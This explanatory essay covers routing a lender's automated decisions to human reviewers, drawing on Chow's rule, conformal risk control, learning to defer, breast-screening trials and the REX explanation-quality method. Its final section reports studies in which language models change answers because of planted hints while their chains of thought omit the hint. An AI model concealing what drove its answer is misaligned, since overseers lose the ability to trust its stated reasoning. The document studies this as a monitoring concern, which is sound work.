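A tested score puts the lender's applications in a useful order, but it doesn't determine how far down the list officers should go. The lender has used a threshold of 80% because about 1,500 applications a month score below it, which is the most staff can review. Whether 80% is a good threshold depends on what a mistake costs, what a review costs and how often the officers are right.

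### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters, gave the standard answer in 1970. Set the cost of a wrong output to 1 and the cost of a review to *d*. If the system decides a case with confidence *p*, the output is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is also 1 − *p*. If the reviewer is always right, a review costs *d* and nothing more. Reviewing is cheaper when *d* is less than 1 − *p*, which gives the rule:

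send the case to a person when *p* < 1 − *d*

Say a wrong loan decision costs the lender £500 on average and a 20-minute review costs £20. Then *d* is 20 ÷ 500 = 0.04 and the threshold is 0.96. At that confidence the model is wrong once in 25 cases, so a review saves £20 on average, the same as it costs.

Officers also make mistakes. If an officer's decision is wrong with probability *r*, a review costs *d* + *r* on average, and the threshold falls to 1 − *d* − *r*. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a case should go to a person when the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by at least the cost of asking. The lender's threshold is 0.92 if officers are wrong 4% of the time, and 0.81 for hard applications, where they are wrong 15% of the time.

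The applicant with a few months of credit history, whom the model refused with 52% confidence, is an extreme case. If officers who see the same thin file are wrong 45% of the time, the threshold is 0.51 and the refusal stands without a review. The refusal may still be unsound, but another look at the same file isn't worth £20. The lender would do better to ask for bank statements or to stop using the model on such applicants.

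A single error rate is a rough measure, because officers may be better at confirming correct outputs than at catching wrong ones. The planted-error test gives a hit rate *H* and a false-alarm rate *F*. With these, a review pays when:

chance that the output is wrong > (*d* + *F*) ÷ (*H* + *F*)

This is the earlier break-even formula with the cost of the review added. For officers who catch 80% of errors and overturn 5% of correct outputs, the break-even point is 0.09 ÷ 0.85 = 10.6%, so the threshold is about 0.89.

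All these thresholds are valid only if the confidence scores are calibrated. The lender's scores between 90% and 97% are about seven points too high, so most of those outputs would pass a 92% threshold and skip review, even though officers with a 4% error rate should review them.

The £500 figure also depends on whose losses the lender counts. A wrongful approval might cost the lender £900, and a wrongful refusal only £200 in lost profit. If reviewers were always right, an approval would then need 97.8% confidence to skip review, and a refusal 90%. If the lender also counted £700 of harm to a wrongly refused applicant, who may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, the two thresholds would be equal. Chow's rule works with any of these figures, so someone has to justify the lender's choice.

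### When staff can review only 1,500 cases

The table applies the rule to the lender's score bands, with officers who are wrong 4% of the time. The net saving is £500 times the drop in the chance of a wrong decision, minus £20 for the review.

| Confidence band | Outputs | Wrong | Net saving per review | Net saving for the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 600 | 36% | £140 | £84,000 |
| 70–80% | 900 | 26% | £90 | £81,000 |
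| 80–90% | 2,000 | 16% | £40 | £80,000 |
| 90–97% | 1,000 | 12% | £20 | £20,000 |
| Above 97% | 5,500 | 2% | −£30 | −£165,000 |

On cost alone, officers should review the first four bands, or 4,500 applications. They only have time for the first two, and reviewing those saves £165,000 a month. Reviewing the other 3,000 applications would save a further £100,000 after paying for the officers' time. The lender's threshold is therefore 80% because it has too few officers, and outputs just above the threshold are still worth checking. The lender should hire more reviewers if it can find people who review as well as its present staff at £20 a case.

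Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, prove that the best way to use a fixed review budget is to rank cases by how much a person's input would reduce the expected loss, then take them from the top until the budget runs out. The lender's budget is 15% of its applications. If officers are equally good at every kind of case, this ranking matches the ranking by confidence.

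The lender must also decide what to do when the workload changes. With a fixed threshold of 80%, officers might receive 2,400 applications in a bad month. If the lender instead set a fixed quota of 1,500, an application that scores 78% would be reviewed in a quiet month but not in a busy one, so an applicant's chance of review would depend on who else applied. A lender that wants to treat similar cases the same way would keep the threshold fixed and let the queue grow, even though decisions would take longer.

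### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the system decides without a reviewer. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. For a threshold *t*:

coverage = outputs with confidence of at least *t* ÷ all outputs

selective risk = wrong outputs with confidence of at least *t* ÷ outputs with confidence of at least *t*

| Officers review scores below | Reviews | Coverage | Wrong outputs nobody reviews | Selective risk |
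|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 70% | 600 | 94% | 784 | 8.3% |
| 80% | 1,500 | 85% | 550 | 6.5% |
| 90% | 3,500 | 65% | 230 | 3.5% |
| 97% | 4,500 | 55% | 110 | 2.0% |

The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. If the lender chose its reviews at random, the curve would be flat at 10%. The lender has to operate at 85% coverage, so a confidence score that does better only at 30% would not help it. It can compare two scores by drawing both curves and reading off the risk at 85%.

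Raising the confidence threshold can improve accuracy but leave the system few cases to decide. Doku tested a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways and was right about 35% of the time. Accuracy rose each time he raised the threshold, reaching 86% at 0.6 and 98.6% at 0.95. But the model would have decided only 8% of stays at 0.6 and 0.9% at 0.95, leaving staff to handle nearly all of them.

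Doku's Confidence Gate Theorem rests on the condition that no band of scores may be more accurate than the outputs above it. This condition follows from simple averaging. The lender's outputs with scores above 90% are right 96.5% of the time, the weighted average of 98% for the 5,500 highest and 88% for the next 1,000. Removing the lower band raises the average only because that band is less accurate than the rest. Doku calls a violation an "inversion zone". Under his stricter condition, which is easier to test with a rank correlation, the higher-scoring of any two cases must be at least as likely to be right.

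He describes both conditions as straightforward but useful to check before deployment. In one of his tests, on advertising data, a score with hand-set weights sorted customers into three tiers, and 9.3% of the lowest tier bought, compared with 6.9% of the middle tier. A regression on the same features restored the right order, so an inversion may only mean that the score was badly built. The repair is harder when the data drifts over time. On film ratings, re-estimating the threshold from the latest ratings produced 14 breaks in the expected pattern, compared with 11 when he left it alone.

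The theorem covers only the outputs that the system keeps. It would hold for the lender even if officers made every reviewed decision worse.

### Bounding the error rate with held-out data

Calculating the risks in the table requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In practice, the lender estimates the risks from a sample, which may contain unusually few mistakes by chance. Suppose the lender wants at most 5% of unreviewed outputs to be wrong. Underwriters redo 400 held-out outputs with scores above 90% and find 14 mistakes, or 3.5%. The standard binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 5.4% on the error rate with 95% confidence, so the lender can't yet claim to have met its target. The underwriters then redo 300 outputs with scores above 97% and find 6 mistakes. The upper limit is now 3.9%, so a threshold of 97% meets the target at the same confidence level.

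If the lender tried 20 thresholds and kept the most lenient one that passed, there would be 20 chances for a threshold to pass by luck. Doku describes a method called Learn then Test, which treats choosing a threshold as a multiple-testing problem. One simple version tests the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first that fails.

*Conformal* methods give guarantees without assuming that the model is any good or that the data follow a particular distribution. One of them, conformal risk control, chooses the lowest threshold for which:

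(held-out cases that are wrong and above the threshold + 1) ÷ (all held-out cases + 1) ≤ target

With 999 held-out applications and a target of 5%, the system may be wrong on up to 49 that score above the threshold. At the lender's error rates, there would be about 55 such errors with a threshold of 80% and about 23 with a threshold of 90%, so the method would choose a threshold in between. On average, the system would then be wrong, without review, on at most 5% of all new applications, including those sent to people in the total. That limit would allow 500 mistakes a month among roughly 8,200 unreviewed outputs, a selective risk of about 6%.

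Another conformal method gives each applicant a set of possible answers that contains the right answer 95% of the time. If the set contains only "approve", the system approves. If it contains both answers, the case goes to an officer. More than 5% of the system's own decisions can be wrong, because the 5% error rate is measured across all applicants, including those sent to an officer. If 40% of the sets contain both answers, none of those can be wrong, so every mistake falls in the other 60%. The error rate there is 5 ÷ 60, or 8.3%.

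These guarantees depend on *exchangeability*, which means that new applications must look as though they came from the same pool as the held-out ones, in random order. If interest rates double, the guarantee lapses, and the software won't warn anyone. The guarantee is also an average over all applicants, so the error rate for self-employed people could be far above 5%. It also depends on how accurately the underwriters judged which held-out outputs were wrong. According to Doku, newer conformal methods can often restore the guarantee when data drift, but they don't improve how well a bad score ranks cases.

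### Learning to defer

Confidence measures how hard a case is for the model, which may differ from how hard it is for an officer. Of the 600 applications with scores below 70%, 400 might be thin files on which officers are wrong 30% of the time. Reviewing one saves £500 × (0.36 − 0.30) − £20 = £10. The 80–90% band might include 500 applications with payslips and bank statements that officers can compare with the form, which might reduce their error rate to 2%. Reviewing one of these saves £500 × (0.16 − 0.02) − £20 = £50. Reviewing 400 of the documented applications instead of the 400 thin files would save another £16,000 a month, even though the model is more confident about the documented ones.

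*Learning to defer* trains a rule to make this comparison for each case. Madras and colleagues set out the approach in 2018, as a way to make the combined decisions of people and models both more accurate and fairer. In its usual form, training tries to minimise:

loss = 1 if the system decides and is wrong; 1 + *d* if the person decides and is wrong; *d* if the person decides and is right; otherwise 0

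Software can't minimise a count of mistakes directly, because tiny adjustments to a model usually leave the count unchanged. It minimises a smoother *surrogate* instead, but a badly chosen one can lead to the wrong rule. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag treated "hand over the case" as one more answer beside "approve" and "refuse". They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, their surrogate leads to the best rule.

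The training data must show what a person decided on each case as well as the right answer. The lender has officers' decisions only for cases that triggered a review, so it would first have to give officers a random selection of cases. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer expert decisions because it consults at most one expert on each training case. The paper reports the same accuracy as the standard method with fewer than 40% of the consultations. However, the method assumes that the right answers are already known, and those are the hardest data for a lender to obtain.

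Soen and colleagues leave the model as it is and train only the deferral rule, which would suit a lender that bought its model from a supplier. The lender could also change the share of cases it sends to people without retraining the rule.

Pugnana and colleagues question whether the system should choose between model and person at all. In their example, the right answer is one of four and depends on two facts. The model has one fact and the expert has the other, so each can only narrow the answer to two possibilities and is right half the time. No rule for choosing between them does better, but a model that also receives the expert's fact is always right. At the lender, the officer might learn over the phone that the electrician has just signed a two-year contract. If she could enter the contract and rerun the model, the decision would use both her information and the model's.

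The test used about 4,400 chest X-rays and simulated experts based on real doctors' labels. Feeding the model only the expert's verdict did no better than ordinary deferral. Accuracy improved by up to about 5% when the expert gave a probability for each of four conditions, but with experts consulted on 90% of the images. The combination beat both the expert alone and the model alone only when experts saw at least 95% of the images. A lender that can review 15% of its cases can't count on the same gain.

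In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a rule that chooses both the reviewer and the information to buy for that reviewer. For example, a £5 bank report that cuts a junior officer's error rate from 15% to 8% is worth buying because it saves £35, but the same report might make no difference to a senior officer. The obvious training method multiplies a loss for choosing the reviewer by a loss for choosing the information. They found that, with this method, an expensive source that nobody would use can count against a reviewer who does best without it. Their own method had the lowest average loss at every price they tried on two datasets, though they measured this on development data.

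These methods all need an estimate of how often the officer reviewing a case is right, but an officer's accuracy can change. An error rate measured on a mixed sample may not hold for an officer who sees only doubtful cases all day.

### CoDoC, an early medical test

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) applied the same comparison to medical images in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their system, CoDoC, needs the diagnostic model's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each past patient. It uses these to learn at which scores the model has been more reliable than clinicians. It leaves new cases with those scores to the model and sends the rest to a clinician.

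On UK breast screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, missed no more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% at the same rate of missed cases, but for only three of the five commercial models tested. The researchers tested CoDoC on past cases, so the study can't show how clinicians would have behaved when using the system.

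### MASAI: a score that sets the number of readers

Breast screening has since provided the best field evidence on routing by score. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, about 90% of the total according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

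*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the researchers' interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). In a later analysis, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, a 29% increase with AI support, and radiologists had 44% less reading work.

Finding more cancers doesn't show how many the radiologists missed. For that, the researchers waited two years and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

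| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would be more than 20% worse on interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the researchers could only just rule that out, and they could not show that AI-supported reading was better. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the difference, 82 cancers against 93, was not significant. It could easily be chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports it as "fewer missed cancer cases". The gain in sensitivity was significant (*p* = 0.031). Sensitivity can rise because screening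 picks up harmless growths, but here it rose for invasive cancers and not for *in situ* ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

The software both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. One reader with good markings may have done better than two without them, whatever the threshold.

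The meaning of a score can also change with a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%, so under either version the rule would have sent most of these missed cancers to a single reader. Scores can also shift at a new location. When Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites without influencing care, its scores had shifted from those in earlier data, and *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that it needed new thresholds.

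### PRAIM: a score that prompts a second look

In Germany's PRAIM study, a high AI score could prompt a radiologist to reconsider a judgement. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on 461,818 women at 12 sites, where two radiologists read every mammogram. The software had two thresholds. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, nearly 60% of the total, as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had already judged the images unsuspicious.

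At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women. The software scored 3,959 of their examinations above the alert threshold, and radiologists had passed 2,233 of these as unsuspicious. After seeing the alert, they changed their minds about 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. One alert in eleven led to a diagnosis, compared with about six cancers found per 1,000 women screened in this population. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

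After statistical adjustment, radiologists with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with the software and 38.3 without it, which is not a significant difference.

The adjustment matters a great deal because PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some used it to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with one that compares examinations that were similarly likely to be read with AI support. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Several robustness checks supported the adjusted figures, but those figures are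 still weaker evidence than MASAI's. Vara, which sells the software, employs at least one of the authors.

Most of the increase came from ductal carcinoma *in situ*, an early form that may never become dangerous. Radiologists found 1.4 cases per 1,000 with the software and 0.8 without. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, was not significant. Counting interval cancers would help show whether the extra detections helped patients, but that takes two to three years of follow-up after screening, and Eisemann and colleagues left it to later analyses.

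A radiologist looked at every mammogram in both studies, whereas nobody looks at 8,500 of the lender's applications. This difference matters because MASAI is good evidence for using a score to decide which cases get a second opinion, but removing the first opinion is a larger step. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, reading work would have fallen by 57% and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations with that tag, and skipping those readings would have missed all of them.

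### One threshold and unequal groups

A threshold that lowers the overall error rate can raise it for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found that letting a model withhold its less confident answers improved average accuracy on five image and text datasets but tended to widen the gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the model withheld more answers. The problem was worst when the model relied on a shortcut that works for most people but fails for a minority.

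The same could happen at the lender if the model treats a high declared income as a sign of safety, which is less reliable for the self-employed. The figures here are invented but add up to the totals in the coverage table:

| Officers review scores below | Unreviewed self-employed applicants | Of those, wrong | Other unreviewed applicants | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 600 | 179 (30%) | 7,900 | 371 (4.7%) |
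| 90% | 300 | 104 (35%) | 6,200 | 126 (2.0%) |
| 97% | 100 | 40 (40%) | 5,400 | 70 (1.3%) |

Each higher threshold cuts the overall risk but raises it for self-employed applicants whose cases nobody reviews, an increase that the overall figure hides. Officers also review more cases at each higher threshold, so the number of unreviewed mistakes falls for self-employed and other applicants alike. The higher threshold therefore isn't necessarily worse for self-employed applicants as a group, but a high score is weak evidence that the decision in their case is correct.

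Separate calibration for self-employed applicants would deal with much of this by sending more of them to officers. Reviewing all 600 would take 40% of the officers' time. It would save about £109 a case, compared with £90 in the 70–80% band, so the fairer choice here also saves more money. That won't always be true, and if the law protects the group, the lender needs legal advice before using membership to set a score. Jones and colleagues preferred to fix the model. When they trained it to be about equally accurate for every group before withholding any predictions, withholding them helped every group.

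Reviewers can also be unfair. If officers are harsher than the model on self-employed applicants, sending the officers more of these cases would do harm. A deferral rule trained on the officers' record could take that into account.

The screening studies are more reassuring. In PRAIM, the detection rate rose by 12% to 23% in every subgroup by age, breast density and screening round, although several of the increases were not significant on their own. MASAI's gain in sensitivity was also consistent across age and breast density. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports no systematic demographic disparities in 115,973 British mammograms. Each result applies only to one system and the groups its researchers checked, so the lender has to draw its own risk–coverage curve for every group it cares about.

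### Auditing what nobody reviews

With a threshold of 80%, 550 wrong outputs a month reach applicants without a review. These errors are missing from the officers' records, which cover only cases that triggered a review. If the lender retrains its deferral rule on those records alone, the training data will include none of the mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

Moving 100 of the 1,500 reviews to a random sample of unreviewed outputs would cost about £9,800 a month. The lender would give up 100 reviews in the 70–80% band, worth £90 each, and lose about £8 on each random one, because most of those outputs are right. A year of sampling would measure the selective risk at 6.5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. The sample would cost far less than the £100,000 a month at stake in the bands just above the threshold, and without it the lender couldn't know that reviews in those bands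 were worth doing.

The sample needs better reviewers than the ordinary queue does. Officers who are wrong 4% of the time would miss a few real mistakes but wrongly object to many more correct outputs, because most outputs are correct. They would report an error rate of about 10% when the true rate is 6.5%. Having a second underwriter check every objection would remove most of the false ones.

Random reviews can also find kinds of error that no trigger covers. If 20 unreviewed applications a month have an extra zero in the income, like the one the model approved with 97% confidence, a monthly sample of 100 has about a 21% chance of including at least one. Over a year, the chance is 94%. Once an officer finds one, the lender can add a trigger for any income that is ten times the payslip figure.

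A sample this size is too small to detect very rare errors. Radiologists in PRAIM found one cancer in about every 7,700 examinations tagged normal, and 1,200 random reviews would probably have found none. Finding such errors requires tracking what happens to people afterwards, as MASAI did with interval cancers. The lender can find wrongful approvals by tracking defaults, but to find wrongful refusals it would have to approve a small random share of the applicants it now refuses and see how many repay.

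## Using poor explanations as a reason for review

Random checks are a slow way to find mistakes in outputs above the confidence threshold. As another way to find them, Stradiotti and colleagues propose that a person take any case where the system can't satisfactorily explain its output, however high its confidence score.

The argument for giving explanation quality its own threshold has three premises: a model can be confident in an output that rests on the wrong features, its confidence score doesn't reveal this, and a user who sees a bad explanation may then accept a wrong output.

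The first premise is easy to accept. Suppose many past defaulters had applied through the same price-comparison website. The model might then refuse, with 95% confidence, everyone who applies through that site, including people who would repay.

In the reoffending study by Dodge and colleagues, race had so little weight that it flipped only borderline predictions, which a confidence threshold would have caught. But a heavily weighted feature can push the score far from the decision boundary, which raises confidence. Confidence scores are therefore most likely to miss a wrong feature when the model relies on it heavily.

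The third premise alone does not justify reviewing a confident output. Officers never see the explanations for the 8,500 applications that the lender's model decides alone, so a poor one cannot mislead them. For an application already in the queue, the lender could hide the explanation. To justify reviewing a confident output, the lender must also believe that outputs with poor explanations are wrong more often, or that some of these outputs are unacceptable even when the prediction is right.

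*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) offers a little evidence that wrong outputs tend to come with poor explanations. Participants who were helping to train a model also rated its explanations, and their average ratings differed between correct and incorrect predictions. But they may just have given lower ratings when they disagreed with the prediction. Stradiotti and colleagues designed their method to stop users from receiving unsatisfactory explanations, and they don't claim that it makes decisions more accurate.

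### Four combinations

An explanation can be poor because it misdescribes the model, for example by naming features that barely affect the output, or because it accurately reveals a bad reason for the output. An officer shouldn't rely on an inaccurate explanation, but she does need to see an accurate one that reveals a bad reason.

| Confidence | Explanation | Case at the lender | Suggested route |
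|---|---|---|---|
| High | Sound | A teacher, approved at 98% because she has repaid every loan for 12 years | The decision stands, subject to random checks |
| High | Poor | A nurse, refused at 95% mainly because she has moved house four times | An officer reviews the refusal and sees which reason triggered the review |
| Low | Sound | The electrician, refused at 62% for a short trading history and a high card balance | An officer reviews it with the explanation and asks for recent accounts |
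| Low | Poor | An applicant with a few months of credit history, refused at 52% for reasons that change on every run | An officer works without the explanation and asks for bank statements |

The nurse's application is the one a confidence threshold misses. Before an officer reviews it, software can replace her house moves with a typical value and run the model again. If the score barely changes, the explanation method is at fault, and the lender should fix that instead of spending 20 minutes on her application. If the score changes a lot, the model is refusing her for moving house, which the lender considers an unfair reason.

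Such reviews compete with others for the officers' time. Under the earlier cost assumptions, reviewing an application with a score of 70–80% saves £90. A review triggered by a poor explanation would save as much only if at least 26% of the flagged outputs were wrong:

£500 × (0.26 − 0.04) − £20 = £90

Only 2% of the lender's outputs with scores above 97% are wrong, so the trigger would have to pick out a group with 13 times that error rate. If the lender hired more officers, an error rate of 8% in the group would be enough to break even. The lender's policy also matters. If it forbids refusing people for moving house, the nurse's refusal breaks it even if she would have defaulted.

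### Learning which explanations to reject

Stradiotti and colleagues call their method REX, short for "rejector of low-quality explanations". It adds a quality score to the model and the explanation method:

- if φ(*x*, *f*, *e*) < τ, the system withholds its output and a person decides
- otherwise, the system gives both the prediction *f*(*x*) and the explanation *e*(*f*, *x*)

Here *x* is the application, *f* the model, *e* the explanation method, φ the quality score and τ the threshold. The lender could train the quality score like this:

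1. Generate explanations for several hundred applications that the developers did not use to train the model. Each explanation gives every feature a number for its contribution, as SHAP does.
2. Calculate the faithfulness and stability of each explanation.
3. Ask officers to label each explanation good or poor. They can also mark individual features whose numbers look wrong.
4. Train a second, simple model to predict the label from the feature contributions, the faithfulness and the stability. Its output is the quality score.

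The marks on individual features provide extra training examples. Suppose an officer accepts an explanation overall but marks the number for loan purpose as wrong. Her verdict evidently didn't depend on that number, so the software makes copies of the explanation with slightly different numbers for loan purpose and keeps the label "good". For an explanation she called poor, it changes the features she didn't mark. This step improved the results by only about 2%, but the marks take little effort to collect because the person is already looking at the features.

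The quality score doesn't use the applicant's details. Adding them made results worse on several datasets, probably because there were too few labels to learn from. Without those details, the score can't show whether an income matches the payslip. In the case of the extra zero, it could show only that income had made an unusually large contribution.

Stradiotti and colleagues suggest two ways to set τ. The first matches the number of rejected cases to the time people have to review them. A lender that could review 500 more applications a month would choose the value that rejects 5% of test applications. The second rejects the same share of cases as people labelled poor in the training data. If officers labelled 30% of explanations poor, this would send them 3,000 applications a month, twice what they can review. Unlike Chow's rule, neither depends on the cost of a wrong decision.

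### Five datasets with simulated judgements

The researchers first tested REX on five datasets, using a simple linear model for the predictions and SHAP for the explanations. They compared it with four other scores: the model's confidence, how unusual the case was, how unusual the explanation was, and an existing method that learns from human ratings.

The measure was again AUROC, here for ranking sound explanations above poor ones, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance.

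| What the model predicts | Poor explanations | Best of the four other scores | REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a breast cancer patient needs surgery | 33% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Whether a person is asleep or awake | 60% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| A celebrity's gender, from listed attributes | 33% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| A person's income bracket | 27% | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 43% | 0.75 | 0.99 |

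When a sound explanation was paired with a poor one, the sound one came with the higher confidence in 62% of pairs on the breast cancer data and 58% on the income data, slightly better than chance. On the sleep data, this happened in only 24% of pairs, so reviewing the least confident outputs first would have found fewer poor explanations than choosing outputs at random.

A value far below 0.5 is informative, because reversing the rule turns 0.24 into 0.76. High confidence was the warning sign on the sleep data, but the reversed rule would score only 0.38 on the breast cancer data. The lender can't tell whether high or low confidence is the warning sign in its own system until people have judged some of its explanations.

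The way the researchers made the labels inflates REX's results. They counted an explanation as poor if it was among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, and REX received both measurements as inputs. They also counted it as poor if it failed a simulated human judgement, in which software compared the feature contributions with a fixed list. On the reoffending data, the list marked race and sex as irrelevant, and an explanation failed if either made any contribution. A one-line rule could reproduce that judgement exactly, so the 0.99 is weak evidence of how well REX would learn from real people.

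Another weakness of the breast cancer result is that the model behind it had a balanced accuracy of 55%, when guessing would give 50%. Few organisations would use such a model, whatever its explanations looked like.

### Football fans as judges

For a test with real people, Stradiotti and colleagues used a model that estimates the probability that a football shot results in a goal. They trained it on 21,337 shots from four European leagues and generated explanations of its estimates for 1,050 shots from Italy's top division. The model used only five features, such as the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position.

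In the study, 175 people who watch and play football each judged explanations for 30 shots, so that every explanation had five judges. Participants saw a diagram of the players' positions, the model's estimate and an arrow for each feature showing whether it raised or lowered the estimate. They rated how closely the explanation matched the one they would have given, on a scale from 1 to 5. An explanation with an average rating below 3 counted as poor.

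| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| REX | 0.64 |
| Existing method that learns from human ratings | 0.53 |
| How unusual the explanation is | 0.49 |
| The model's confidence | 0.46 |
| How unusual the shot is | 0.39 |

REX's advantage over the others was statistically significant. The 0.46 for confidence varied by about 0.07 between repetitions of the analysis, so it is better read as no relationship than as a reversed one.

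Suppose that 20% of the lender's explanations are poor, that its officers can review 500 applications, and that the quality scores of sound and poor explanations follow two equally wide bell curves. At 0.64, the 500 applications with the lowest quality scores would include about 200 with poor explanations. A random 500 would include 100, and the 500 with the lowest confidence would include about 80 if confidence did as badly as it did in football. Finding twice as many poor explanations as a random selection would is useful, but officers would still review 300 applications with sound explanations.

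That estimate may be optimistic. The researchers dropped some inattentive participants and every explanation on which the judges disagreed widely, which left 718 of the 1,050. A lender can't drop its disputed cases. Its model would probably also have more features than the football model, and more overlap between them. The researchers avoided overlap because it made explanations harder for people to judge.

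A deeper worry is that the fans' labels measure whether an explanation agreed with their own view of the game, and the model may use a real pattern that they missed. If officers wrongly believe that the age of a bank account is irrelevant, a quality score trained on their labels would flag sound decisions that rest on it. Before relying on the score, the lender could check for this by having underwriters redo 200 flagged outputs and 200 unflagged ones with similar confidence, then comparing the error rates. Stradiotti and colleagues did not make that comparison.

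### Simpler triggers

Collecting hundreds of labels is a lot of work, and the lender might prefer a rule that needs none.

A case could go to an officer when two explanation methods disagree, for example when LIME puts house moves first and SHAP puts the card balance first. But such methods disagree so often that this rule could easily use up all 1,500 reviews. Stradiotti and colleagues did not test disagreement, and the closest thing they tested was stability. Used alone with LIME, stability scored 0.50 on the breast cancer data and 0.55 on the sleep data, even though unstable explanations counted as poor by definition. These scores give little reason to expect disagreement to work well. Disagreement could instead be a reason to hide the explanation from an officer who is already reviewing the case, which would need no extra reviews.

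Another rule flags explanations that differ from earlier ones. Software measures the distance from a new explanation to the most similar ones on record, much as it can to find unusual applications. The rule scored between 0.57 and 0.68 with SHAP on the breast cancer, sleep and income data, but only 0.41 and 0.44 with LIME on the first two. The football result was no better than chance. An unusual explanation may belong to an unusual but straightforward case, such as an applicant with a large inheritance.

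The lender could also list reasons that its policy forbids and flag any output where one of them ranks near the top. This rule is easy to explain to staff and auditors, and it would have sent the nurse's refusal to an officer. The evidence for it is thin, and the reoffending data can't add any because the researchers built the same rule into the labels. The rule also misses stand-ins for forbidden reasons, such as postcode, and SHAP can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. If the model relies on something unlawful in every case, the lender should retrain it rather than correct refusals one at a time. The rule suits reasons, such as moving house, that the lender accepts as minor considerations but not as the main one. The lender could run it on last month's applications to see how many reviews it would require.

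Human judgement seems to be the part of REX that these rules can't replace. On the sleep data, a version trained only on the simulated human labels scored 0.76, against 0.77 for the full method and 0.67 for faithfulness alone. Over all five datasets, though, the full method beat the human-only version by 13% on average.

### Reasons that a language model writes

Suppose the lender has a language model read each file, recommend a decision and write down its reasons. Many models produce a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning written before the final answer. An officer might read this text as a record of how the model reached its recommendation, and a trigger could search it for forbidden reasons, but both uses require the text to mention what drove the answer.

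Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the same design to 12 models whose weights are public:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
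3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In 41,832 runs, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Overall, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor guide to its rate. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

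| Hint | Cases where it changed the answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

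A lender should worry about the less scandalous hints. A broker's note that "an experienced underwriter would approve this" resembles the expert hint, which the models failed to acknowledge nearly half the time.

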